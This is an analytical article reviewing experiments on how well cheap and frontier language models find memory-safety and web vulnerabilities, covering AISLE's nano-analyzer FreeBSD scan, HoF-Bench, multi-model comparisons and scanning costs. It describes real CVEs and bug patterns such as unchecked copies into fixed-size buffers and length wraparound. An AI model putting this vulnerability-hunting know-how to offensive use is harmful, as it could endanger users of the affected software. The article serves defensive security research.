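The models ranked the right flaw first in 3 of 80 runs on whole files and in 66 of 80 on single functions. A few of these counts are uncertain, but no plausible correction would close the gap between whole files and single functions. Semgrep's summary totals don't always match its run-by-run results, and its text reports no successes for DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function.

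Semgrep also recorded which of the three facts about the OpenBSD bug each answer contained. With only the function to read, 32 of the 40 answers mentioned the missing check and 29 mentioned the nonexistent list entry. Only four mentioned the wraparound, and one of those, from DeepSeek, still concluded that the code was safe. This is good evidence that models relied heavily on Fort's hint, since even flagship models usually missed the wraparound, which the hint had supplied.

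Semgrep concludes that none of the five models found the two bugs without "extremely revealing hints". That's fair for the OpenBSD bug but too strong for the FreeBSD one. The three flagship models identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs when given the function and a generic request. They did not get full marks because Semgrep wanted them to state the 400-byte limit or the size of the overflow it allows, and that limit is set outside the function.

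Semgrep left out GPT-OSS-20b and the other small models in Fort's test, so its results don't compare small models with large ones. They show that a single reading of a long file is a poor way to use even an expensive model. Eight failures also don't prove that a model can't find a bug, because a model with a 10% chance of finding it on each run would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

The results gave some support for mixing models. On the OpenBSD file, Qwen mentioned the right function in all eight runs and Opus in none. On the FreeBSD file, Opus mentioned the right function in seven runs and Qwen in one. In nearly all of these runs, though, the model led with a different bug, which somebody would have had to check first.

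Vidoc Security Lab's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tests Fort's claim that a harness can isolate the code for a model to examine. Vidoc, which sells a product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. The model under test first divided the file into sections, without a human choosing the lines, and a separate agent examined each section, with permission to look at other files. The FreeBSD file became 42 sections, and the flawed function was number 30.

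Opus and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD bug in all three runs. Opus also found the OpenBSD bug in all three, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models reproduced a flaw in the cryptography library Botan every time, but had only partial success with the FFmpeg bug and with one in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model found where a check was missing but misunderstood what the check was for.

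Opus had missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so dividing up the file may explain why it went from never finding the bug to always finding it. The comparison isn't exact, since the two companies used different prompts and each judged its own results. Still, the result counts against antirez's idea that models weaker than Mythos can't see the real problem. Niels Provos, who wrote the flawed OpenBSD code 27 years ago, also wondered what orchestration could do. Risky Business' *Mythos smythos! How to find 0day with lesser models* (2026) reports that Provos has found zero-days with older models.

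Vidoc's result is better evidence about harnesses than about small models, because Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best public model at the time. Vidoc also started from the right file and doesn't report how many false reports came from the other 41 FreeBSD sections. It reports a cost of under $30 a file. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files, so reading all of them this way could cost up to about $1 million.

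### Small models on whole files

About a week after the first tests, Fort responded to the criticism that the models had been given too much help by releasing nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple open-source scanner. It puts every file through the same steps without deciding where to look. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, noting where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. Another call uses that briefing to look for bugs. The model then reviews each report several times and can search the rest of the code for relevant lines, and a final call settles doubtful cases. AISLE first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file with the NFS bug, using the versions from before and after the fix, and then ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel.

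| Model | Found the flaw | Ignored the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B took part in both of AISLE's FreeBSD tests. With the isolated function and no triage, they found the flaw in all nine runs and recognised the repair in five of nine. With the whole file and the scanner, they found the flaw in six of nine and recognised the repair in eight of nine. The harness gave up some recall for a large gain in precision, roughly as Fort had said a harness should. The samples are small, and the test on repaired code counted only reports of this bug, so a model could have raised any number of other false alarms about the file and still scored three out of three.

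Another objection, from the security researcher Sean Heelan as quoted in tl;dr sec, is that the scanner's prompt contained an example of the pattern being tested, an unchecked copy into a fixed-size buffer. Fort openly says the prompts are tuned for memory-safety bugs and presents this as a way of building expertise into the harness. A working scanner's prompt should certainly cover a pattern this common, but finding another instance of it is weak evidence that the scanner can find bugs that nobody wrote an example for.

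Fort's results suggest that such bugs are a problem for the simple scanner. It reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had previously found in OpenSSL, the encryption library. It never detected some of them, whichever model it used. Fort expects it to miss many of AISLE's more complex finds. The published results for known bugs don't include the OpenBSD SACK flaw, so the best evidence that a small model can detect it is still the single hinted answer from GPT-OSS-120b.

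In June 2026, the security researcher clearbluejar repeated the experiment in *System Over Model, Tested*, running nano-analyzer with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B on the whole directory that contains the NFS bug, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. Both models had found the bug when scanning its file alone, but missed it in the directory scans. Gemma dismissed the overflow, citing a length check that the code doesn't contain. GPT-OSS-20b reported the overflow but judged it valid in only one of three triage rounds, so the scanner dropped it.

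Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the overflow in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's report passed triage in 11 of 14 further tries. A single run can mislead in either direction, which is also a reason to be careful with AISLE's three-run scores. The experiments cost about $12 in total.

Repetition didn't help with the false reports. Gemma's directory scan had produced 157 candidates, of which 30 remained after triage. After checking all 30 against the source code, clearbluejar found one real defect, an unrelated locking error, which gives a precision of about 3%. The list did not include the serious vulnerability known to be in the directory.

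In an extra step, the same model traced each surviving report back to a point where outside data enters the program, and rejected the report if an attacker couldn't reach the faulty line. This cut Gemma's list from 30 reports to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. The original lists didn't include the NFS bug, so clearbluejar supplied that report separately, and the new step kept it all five times. Neither directory scan therefore produced a short list that included the bug, although the reruns suggest that a repeat scan often would.

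The researcher also gave the flawed and repaired functions, without hints, to five set-ups of local models, and four told the two versions apart. One of the four used GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed on the repaired function in all three of AISLE's plain runs. How often a small model reports a flaw that isn't there seems to depend heavily on how it is prompted.

Fort has since moved the argument from these reproductions to new discoveries. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* reports that three of the eight security advisories FreeBSD published in April 2026 came from Anthropic and three from AISLE. Fort also says that AISLE examined curl after Mythos had found one minor vulnerability there, and found six more that received CVEs. New CVEs are stronger evidence than reproductions of a known bug, because nobody could have written the answer into the prompt. But they don't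 settle what a small model can do, because Fort credits a strong harness and cheaper models fine-tuned for the task, whereas the April tests used off-the-shelf models. The curl comparison also favors the scanner that goes second, since it counts what the first one missed but not what the second would have missed.

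## A cheap model scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel

AISLE also used nano-analyzer to look for new bugs. Over a weekend in April 2026, Fort ran it on the kernels of FreeBSD and OpenBSD, with GPT-5.4-nano as the default model. Nobody selected the code for the model or hinted at what was wrong with it, so the main objection to AISLE's tests on isolated functions didn't apply.

### How the scanner works

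Nano-analyzer is a single Python file of about 1,700 lines. The model can't choose what to read next, make a plan or run code, and its only tool is a text search of the project. It handles each file independently. As in the test on the NFS file, it writes a briefing on the file, looks for bugs and then triages its own reports.

According to clearbluejar, the prompt for the bug search includes five questions about the code and a worked example with three bugs. The model rates the severity of each suspected bug, and only reports rated medium or higher go to triage. There, a model told to be sceptical searches the rest of the project, five times by default, for a defence that would make the bug harmless. An arbiter, also a cheap model, then reads all the arguments and accepts or rejects the report.

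Each surviving report gets a confidence score, the share of triage rounds that judged it valid. According to the tool's documentation, AISLE's *Nano-analyzer*, each reviewer sees the earlier reviewers' arguments and is encouraged to find new evidence. This may improve the later rounds, but it also makes five votes for a report weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

The text search provides some of the context missing from a single file. In one successful run on the NFS bug, GPT-5.4-nano identified a 400-byte limit, defined elsewhere, that the vulnerable function doesn't enforce. Semgrep had given models lower scores for omitting that limit when they had only the function to read. Still, AISLE warns that the scanner will probably miss bugs that depend on several files interacting and can miss whole categories, including logic flaws and race conditions.

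GPT-5.4-nano also had trouble with simpler tasks. It often returned its findings in the wrong format, so Fort had to write a lot of extra code to read them.

### Tests on known bugs

In the NFS test, the six models together found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18. They did worse on OpenSSL, succeeding in only 11 of 18 runs, with GPT-5.4-nano succeeding in one of three, even though Fort had chosen the vulnerability that the scanner detected most reliably among the 15 AISLE had previously found there. That vulnerability, CVE-2025-11187, is in code that checks whether a password-protected file has been altered.

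### From 35,000 files to 40 reports

The part of FreeBSD that Fort scanned contains about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scanner skipped only very large files and file types unlikely to contain code. The scan took ten hours, at about 58 files a minute, and Fort could have run it faster by sending more requests at once.

Hundreds of reports survived triage. Fort sorted them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Fort writes that "a number of these" were real bugs but doesn't say how many. The post also refers to "30-40 bugs for the full FreeBSD kernel", but that is the number of reports Fort reviewed, many of which may have been false.

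The ranking was probably rough, because five rounds of triage allow only six possible confidence scores and many of the hundreds of reports must have tied. Some real bugs may be among the reports that Fort didn't review.

Hundreds of reports is also surprisingly few for a whole kernel. When clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 of the same kernel's files, 21 reports remained after triage with one model and 30 with another. At that rate, a scan of the whole kernel would have left more than 14,000. Those 50 files handle network requests, though, while much of a kernel consists of definitions and hardware drivers, which give a scanner less to report. Clearbluejar also used different models and three rounds of triage instead of five. A scan of only network code would probably produce many more false reports per file than Fort's did.

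The scan answers the objection about isolated code, at least for the types of bug it found. A cheap model reduced 35,000 files to a list that one person could review in a few days. But the coding assistants that helped with the review were probably stronger than GPT-5.4-nano, and Fort says that model made many mistakes in its own triage. The result therefore supports using a cheap model to search and a stronger one to check, but doesn't show that a cheap model can do the whole job.

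### Two minor bugs in the NFS code

Two of the bugs Fort reported are in the same file as the NFS flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Both are in a function that records the sequence numbers of recent requests so that the server can reject a request that somebody has copied and resent.

The function stores this record in 32-bit blocks and shifts the bits along as new requests arrive. If it shifts a block by exactly 32 places, C doesn't define the result. FreeBSD had fixed the same mistake in another copy of the code in 2017, but nobody had applied the fix to the kernel.

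The other bug is a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. The server checks a request's number and records it in separate steps. If another request advances the record between those steps, the server can write outside the memory set aside for the record. An attacker would need valid credentials and good timing.

Fort describes both bugs as confirmed, which slightly overstates the response from Macklem, who maintains the NFS code. In *Re*, a reply on a public FreeBSD mailing list, Macklem (2026) accepted the first fix within two hours. Macklem tested the shift and thought the worst outcome would be the server discarding valid requests as repeats. Macklem promised to look at the race condition later and agreed with Fort that it was unlikely to cause serious trouble.

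Neither bug poses much of a security threat, but people who knew the file well had missed both. FreeBSD had fixed the Mythos flaw in that file only two weeks earlier, and the commit note by markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, lists Macklem as a reviewer. AISLE had also used the file to test the scanner, so its models had read it dozens of times before the kernel scan. They read most other files only once.

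### The 26-year-old bug

The most important find was a memory-safety bug that had been in FreeBSD's networking code for about 26 years. AISLE named it AISLE-2026-8073, kept the details private, and sent FreeBSD's security team a test that triggered the overflow under AddressSanitizer. Fort wrote at the time that an attacker could probably exploit the bug only in some configurations.

It is probably the bug that FreeBSD fixed on 30 June 2026 as CVE-2026-49420. FreeBSD's *Buffer overflow in libalias RTSP handler* (2026) describes a flaw in libalias, a library that rewrites network addresses so that several machines can share one connection. The library copied rewritten packets for RTSP, a media-streaming protocol, into a fixed-size buffer without checking that they fitted. A machine behind a gateway that used libalias could overflow the buffer and, if the gateway ran libalias in the kernel,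 possibly take over the kernel.

This fits AISLE's description of an old overflow in networking code that matters only in some configurations. The advisory from FreeBSD (2026) also credits Fort, whereas AISLE's April advisories credit a colleague. The identification is still an inference. AISLE's *CVE-2026-49420* lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-49420* (2026) lists 8.8.

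If the two are the same bug, a model costing $0.20 per million input tokens found a serious vulnerability in a mature kernel without anyone telling it where to look. That would be much better evidence for Fort's thesis than the tests on known bugs. The advisory also credits Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, which used an automated discovery engine, and a UC Berkeley project called Antiproof. Apparently the bug wasn't very hard to find once several groups had started scanning.

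After GPT-5.4-nano found the bug, Fort ran all six models on the same file. The table compares the results with those for the OpenSSL flaw.

| Model | OpenSSL flaw | AISLE-2026-8073 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

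The high scores on AISLE-2026-8073 are less impressive than they look. Fort tested the models on this bug because a cheap model had already found it, so other cheap models were likely to find it too. Fort also reports no test on a repaired version of the code, which would have shown whether the models could tell it from the vulnerable version.

GPT-5.4-nano may not have been the best choice for the kernel scan. Across the NFS, OpenSSL and 26-year-old bugs, it succeeded in five of nine runs. GPT-OSS-120b succeeded in nine of ten, and its input tokens cost a fifth as much. These are small samples, but a second pass with GPT-OSS-120b would probably find bugs that the first missed.

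### OpenBSD and AISLE's other finds

The OpenBSD scan has produced far fewer public results. Fort reported several possible bugs to the project and promised details later. In June, Fort reviewed AISLE's record on FreeBSD, OpenSSL and curl but listed nothing from OpenBSD. The OpenBSD scan isn't evidence for either side until a maintainer confirms one of the reported bugs.

AISLE attributes the three confirmed FreeBSD CVEs it announced in April to its full multi-model system, not to nano-analyzer. The system found them on 13 April, and a researcher then verified their impact. Two of the three are outside the kernel, in the program that requests a network address for the computer. All three are evidence for AISLE's commercial product, whose models and costs the company doesn't disclose in detail.

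### What the weekend cost

Fort puts the total API cost under $100, including both kernel scans and all the tests on known bugs. Even if the FreeBSD scan accounted for all of that, it cost less than 0.3 cents a file. Clearbluejar's two scans of about 50 files cost around 12 cents a file, counting reruns. Network code may cost more because it produces more reports to triage. At 12 cents a file, scanning the whole kernel would cost about $4,200.

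Fort's list of what the $100 covered doesn't include the final review. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each check costs $50 to $500, and at that rate reviewing 40 reports would cost $2,000 to $20,000. If the three bugs described here were the only real ones, the scan and review together would have cost between $700 and $6,700 per bug. Coding assistants may have made the review quicker, but it almost certainly cost more than the scan.

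Fort's price table lists GPT-5.4-nano as about 100 times cheaper than Mythos, and GPT-OSS-20b as about 800 times cheaper. The table labels the Mythos price speculative, but the figures match those Anthropic announced. At the December price, Mythos input tokens cost 40 times as much as GPT-5.4-nano's, down from 125 times.

These ratios compare prices per token, but a buyer cares about the price per bug. Fort also contrasts the cheap scan with a Mythos cost "in the tens of thousands of dollars". The nearest figure in Anthropic's account is $20,000 for about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which produced several dozen findings at perhaps $500 each. AISLE's $100 scan produced three published bugs at about $33 each, excluding the cost of review. On those numbers, AISLE's bugs were roughly 15 times cheaper, but the cost of review could cancel the difference. Mythos also did more for the money, since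 it ran the programs and tried to demonstrate each bug. Neither company reports enough about the severity of its finds for a proper comparison.

### How much the scan missed

Nobody knows how many bugs the FreeBSD kernel contains, so nobody can calculate the scan's recall, but FreeBSD's April advisories offer a hint. Four of the eight in Fort's list concern kernel flaws. All four credit people outside AISLE, and two of the four credit Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who used Claude. FreeBSD names joint discoverers, as it did in June, so AISLE probably didn't report any of the four as a result of the scan. Some may have been fixed before the scan, though, and others could be among the reports that Fort never reviewed.

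Fort also didn't run the same scanner over the kernel with a stronger model for comparison. Anthropic's search with Mythos covered hundreds of kernel files, according to clearbluejar, while Fort's covered about 35,000. Fort's finds show that a cheap model can discover new bugs in a large codebase, but not that it would find more of them than Mythos. Measuring recall requires a set of known vulnerabilities, like the 95 on which Simecek and colleagues later tested a scanner of the same design.

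## Ten cheap models tested on 95 known vulnerabilities

In July 2026, Simecek and colleagues at AISLE published HoF-Bench, a test of 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had discovered. It is named after the company's Hall of Fame, which then listed 287 CVEs in 78 projects. The team ran ten cheap models on the vulnerable code to see how many of the 95 each would find again, and whether repeated passes or a mix of models would find more.

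### How the test works

The flaws are in eight open-source projects. Four are written in C (OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server), and the rest are web projects in PHP or JavaScript. For each flaw, the scanner receives one to seven files, including the vulnerable one. The files contain a median of 911 lines. The scanner can also search the rest of the project for text, but it gets no description of the flaw or any other hint. This is harder than Fort's first tests, in which the models were given a single function, but it still skips the step of choosing which code to examine.

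The scanner follows the design of nano-analyzer, but with an optional briefing and three rounds of triage before the arbiter decides. Each pass can raise at most five suspected bugs. Each model made four passes over every flaw's files with the briefing and four without, or 7,600 runs in total.

A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the reports without being told which model had written each one. A report counted only if it identified the same code, root cause, conditions for an attack and impact as the CVE. This standard is strict, but nobody checked the judge's decisions by hand. The judge and five of the ten models come from OpenAI, so the judge may favour reports written in a familiar style.

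The choice of flaws probably matters more. AISLE's AI scanner had already found all of them, so the set leaves out whatever it can't detect. The CVEs were also public, and some models may have been trained on them. Both facts probably make the scores higher than they would be on a random sample of undiscovered bugs.

### What the ten models found

The table gives the number of flaws that each model found at least once in four passes. Prices are for July 2026.

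| Model | Open-weight | Price per million input tokens | Found with briefing | Found without briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | $1.00 | 65 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | $0.09 | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | $0.75 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | $1.50 | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | $0.04 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Yes | $0.14 | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | No | $0.20 | 46 | 47 |
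| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | $0.30 | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | $0.03 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Yes | $0.15 | 38 | 36 |

Price is a poor guide to how well the models in this group find flaws. DeepSeek V4 Flash came within three flaws of the best model for less than a tenth of the input price. GPT-OSS-120b costs a fifth as much as GPT-5.4-nano, which Fort had used for the kernel scan, and did better. With only 95 flaws in the test, each score has a margin of error of about nine flaws either way, so models next to each other in the table could easily change places.

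These results are much better than those Semgrep got in April, when five larger models given whole files ranked the right flaw first in only 3 of 80 runs. The bugs were different, and HoF-Bench gives credit for any report that survives triage, not just the top-ranked one. Still, cheap models in a simple harness can find real flaws in whole files without hints.

How often they do so depends heavily on the programming language.

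| Language | Flaws | Median model found | Best model found | No model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

These figures are for the runs with briefings. All ten models found a database injection in OpenEMR, a medical-records system, while none found certain subtle errors in how curl validates certificates. Flaws in C were harder to find than flaws in JavaScript, even within the same broad category. Among flaws in authorisation and authentication, the only broad category that occurs in all three languages, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw and 3.0 found each C flaw. Flaws in longer files were also harder to find.

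Simecek and colleagues suggest that the point where outside data enters web code is usually visible in the file, whereas a flaw in C more often depends on a state that the program builds up over many function calls, some of them in other files. If so, cheap models are weakest on the kind of software that Anthropic showcased, since operating systems, browsers and video libraries are written largely in C and C++. The total of 65 out of 95 would have been lower with fewer flaws from web applications, which supplied more than half.

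### Briefings and extra triage

The harness's briefing made surprisingly little difference. Of the 950 pairings of a model with a flaw, the models succeeded in 514 with the briefing and 493 without it, a gain of 2.2 percentage points that could be chance. The briefing reduced the number of flaws that every model missed from 16 to 11, so it seems to help with a few hard cases. But it also raised the number of distinct reports from 1,664 to 2,088, about 20 more reports for every additional success.

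More triage had a similarly small effect. With one reviewer instead of three reviewers and an arbiter, the models would have had 974 successes across both conditions instead of 1,007. The longer process kept some correct reports that the first reviewer had rejected, but it also threw out 645 reports that a shorter process would have accepted, 70 of which described the right flaw. Triage accounted for most of the API cost.

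These results complicate AISLE's claim that the system matters more than the model. The best model scored 27 flaws higher than the worst, while adding a briefing changed no model's score by more than six. However, the experiment varied only parts of one harness and didn't compare that harness with a plain prompt or an agent that can run code.

HoF-Bench doesn't measure how many of the reports were false. Every task contains a known flaw, and nobody investigated the reports that described something else, some of which may have been real bugs. The models produced between three and four distinct reports for each flaw they found, so precision would be roughly 25% to 30% if all the others were wrong. That estimate applies to files chosen because they contain a vulnerability. On the FreeBSD directory that clearbluejar scanned with nano-analyzer, where most files had no known flaw, precision was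 about 3%.

### Repeating a scan or changing the model

Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one. On average, a model found in a single pass 68% of the flaws it found in all four. Of the flaws a model found at least once, it missed 62% in at least one of the four passes.

Tal and colleagues found much more consistency, but they used tiny JavaScript programs. Their scorer also gave credit for naming the right type of flaw even if the model pointed to the wrong file. A test by the security company Aikido is closer to HoF-Bench. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and that pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models.

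Repeated passes helped much less than the formula for independent passes predicts. GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 flaws in four passes, so it must have found about 45 or more in one. At that rate, four passes would have found about 88 if the passes were independent and every flaw were equally likely to be found.

To separate luck from lasting blind spots, Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model:

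log-odds of detection = baseline + strength of the scanner − difficulty of the flaw

This gives the average chance of success. The chance for a particular scanner and flaw can be above or below that average, and it stays the same in every pass. A scanner with a low chance of finding a flaw therefore tends to keep missing it, while a different scanner's chance is drawn separately and may be higher.

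If the average chance of detection is 50%, and the chances vary as much as AISLE estimated in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, one model would miss a flaw in all four of its passes 11% of the time. Four equally strong models with one pass each would all miss it only 6% of the time.

The measured gain from mixing models was also modest. One pass from each of the top four models found an expected 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes by Luna. The total rose even though the other three models are individually weaker than Luna. But the team chose the four models after seeing their scores, while a buyer would have to choose in advance.

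Cheap models had a larger advantage in the team's other comparison. Twelve passes divided among three of these models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by Luna found 65 for $128. The two setups differ in price, number of passes and variety of models, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from variety. That may not matter to a buyer who only wants to find more flaws for less money.

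The $62 saved is small compared with the cost of checking the reports, though, since it would pay for one check at the lowest price that Pesoli and colleagues assume. The five extra flaws are worth far more than the saving, provided that the eight extra passes don't add too many false reports. Simecek and colleagues counted distinct reports for each model separately, so the total for the mixture is unknown.

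All ten models together found 84 of the 95 flaws in 40 passes with the briefing. Another 40 passes without it found only one more.

Changing the prompt is a cheaper way to get variety, but it seems to produce less of it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two different models had about 15% of their pooled findings in common, compared with 23% for reviews from different perspectives. It also warns that a low overlap doesn't show that the additional findings are correct. Organising the search differently can help too. According to PentesterLab, Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They found many flaws that agents working independently had missed, and the two groups' results overlapped surprisingly little. But agents that talked to each other also converged too easily and repeated each other's mistakes.

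### The "expensive model trap"

*Silent Failures* makes the strongest numerical case for mixing cheap models. The mixture reached its target of 45 out of 50 flaws for under $1, compared with $41 for repeated scans by the strongest model. A single scan by that model would find only 26.7 of the 50 on average.

The researchers estimated these costs with a statistical model that gives each scanner three separate abilities instead of one, so two scanners can be equally strong overall but good at different flaws. The "trap" is assuming that paying for the strongest model makes a scan reliable. When a scan finds nothing, the model may just have missed the flaw on that run.

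A saving of more than 40 to 1 is far larger than any in HoF-Bench, probably in large part because the researchers had left out flaws that models never detect. HoF-Bench includes such flaws. Reaching the same 90% target there would require finding 86 of the 95 vulnerabilities, but the ten models found only 85 in all 80 passes combined.

The comparison also sets one expensive model against a mixture of cheap ones. Without figures for a single cheap model or a mixture of expensive ones, it is unclear how much of the saving from $41 to $1 comes from lower prices and how much from variety. Still, for flaws that many models can sometimes find, running the strongest model repeatedly looks like a waste of money.

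### Three leading models and one shared finding

Echo, a company that sells security-hardened software, reported a larger difference between models' findings in November 2026. It used the same harness to run Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's announcement, the models raised 446 potential findings. After Echo removed duplicates and reports that didn't hold up, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

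In *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, Smith (2026) describes a flaw that only Mythos caught in a JavaScript package. The package treats a certain kind of bad input as a warning almost everywhere, but in one place the resulting error crashes the whole program. GLM-5.3 missed the flaw because it never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read the code but was looking for a different kind of attack.

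Each model scanned each project only once, so some of the disagreement must be luck, but probably not all of it. If the three lists were about equally long, any two would share roughly 9% of their combined issues. When Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned a codebase twice with the same model, the two scans shared between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws they found. They used different code and a different harness, but the gap between 9% and even 35% is large.

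False reports may account for some of the low overlap, since the 121 issues were potential vulnerabilities, not confirmed ones. The models had rated 55 of them as high or critical, and Echo tried to demonstrate each with an automated attack. It confirmed 31 at high severity. Another 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 didn't work. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, mentions this testing only for the 55 severe issues, which leaves 66 that had passed the filter without a demonstration. One in 121 therefore doesn't measure the overlap among real vulnerabilities.

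GLM-5.3 also wrote the attacks that Echo used to check all three models' findings, although Echo considered it the least reliable at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 failures may therefore reflect faults in the test rather than in the findings, but using the same checker for all three models kept the comparison consistent.

Agreement between the models was a poor sign that a finding was real. All three initially reported the same eight issues, and the filter removed seven of them. A harness that kept only unanimous reports would have been left with one issue and lost nearly all the other findings.

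The runs cost about $22 for GLM-5.3, $30 for Sol and $303 for Mythos. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, Sol did best on one project, and GLM-5.3 found validated issues that the other two missed. Adding GLM-5.3 and Sol to a Mythos run would have cost about $52 more. This is good evidence for using several models, though Echo sells a service that runs several frontier models. None of the three models is small, and the results don't support replacing Mythos with cheap models.

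### The missing frontier model

HoF-Bench doesn't give one either, because it didn't test any frontier models as detectors. Simecek and colleagues class the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, as a frontier-tier model, but it isn't OpenAI's strongest.

*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) describes a test by Vercel, a web-hosting company that also sells access to AI models. Vercel ran Luna, Terra, Sol and other models in the same harness on 50 files from an undisclosed open-source project. The files contain 231 known flaws, and each score is the median of three runs.

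| Model and reasoning effort | Flaws found | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 23 | 82.8% | $5.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 23 | 92.0% | $5.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 49 | 94.3% | $17.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, highest | 53 | 81.2% | $24.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest | 37 | 95.3% | $27.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 71 | 96.3% | $55.98 |

Luna, the best cheap model in HoF-Bench, was about as good at finding flaws as Terra, which costs two and a half times as much per token. Luna matched Terra at medium effort and beat it at the highest. Sol was clearly better than both.

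At medium effort, which HoF-Bench also used, Luna costs less per flaw found in a single pass. But Sol finds more than twice as many flaws, and repeated passes by Luna may not close the gap. Four passes by Luna would cost about $21. If they improved its score by as much as four passes did on average in HoF-Bench, Luna would find about 34 flaws, while Sol finds 49 for $18. The improvement could be larger here because a first pass finds only a tenth of the flaws, leaving more to find, and a mixture of cheap models might do better than Luna alone. At the highest effort, the models are closer. Two passes by Luna cost less than one by Sol, and the second would need to find 18 flaws that the first missed to match Sol. Luna would still produce more false reports.

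## A small model that ranks code from 4,000 projects

HoF-Bench and Vercel's test both supplied files known to contain flaws. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) starts a step earlier, with the choice of which code to read. The researchers, who work at the security company Cyrex and at Deus Rex, searched more than 4,000 open-source C and C++ projects and confirmed 187 memory-safety bugs. Their model, Intern-Decision-4B, is open-weight, has about four billion parameters and runs on a gaming PC. It scores each function instead of writing reports, and the scores set the order in which stronger models and people review the code.

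### From project to confirmed bug

The team tried several ways of choosing projects. File parsers and similar obvious targets yielded little after the first rounds, and choosing by GitHub popularity turned up abandoned and hobby projects. Choosing by how widely Linux distributions and other package collections ship a project worked better, and gave a list of 4,245. For the last rounds, the team added widely packaged projects that had apparently had little fuzzing. It checked 1,278 of these against OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, which covered only six.

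Two kinds of fixed rule then look for suspicious functions without using AI. The first searches a project's history for fixes that added a safety check, then looks for similar code that still lacks the check. The faulty shift that Fort's scan found in FreeBSD's NFS code was this kind of bug.

The second kind of rule matches risky patterns in the current code. One pattern is a fixed-size buffer that receives data whose length depends on the input, as in the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos found. Another is arithmetic on a length that can wrap around before the code copies data. A further test keeps only functions that perform an unsafe memory operation.

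Intern-Decision-4B then scores each remaining function on two questions: whether it handles data from an untrusted source, and whether it has the suspected defect. Functions with a very low score on the first question were dropped from some queues, but otherwise the scores were used only to rank the functions. RoboDuck, a system by the security company Theori, used a similar kind of ranking earlier.

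Finally, stronger coding agents and people check the functions at the top of each queue. A bug counts as confirmed only if a test program crashes under AddressSanitizer and again on a build with extra protections. A person must approve each report before it goes to the maintainers.

### A score without any text

TypeSafe AI introduced decision models as a product category in September 2026 with a closed model called Jev. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-weight model family that includes Intern-Decision-4B.

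An ordinary language model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token takes a forward pass, one run of the input through all the model's layers. (This is unrelated to a scanner's pass over a codebase.) The forward pass produces a number, called a logit, for every token the model could write next.

A decision model needs only one forward pass. The prompt contains the code, a question and a letter for each permitted answer, such as A for no and B for yes. The software reads the logits of those letters, ignores all the others, and converts them into scores that add up to one:

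score of an answer = exp(its logit / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over the permitted answers

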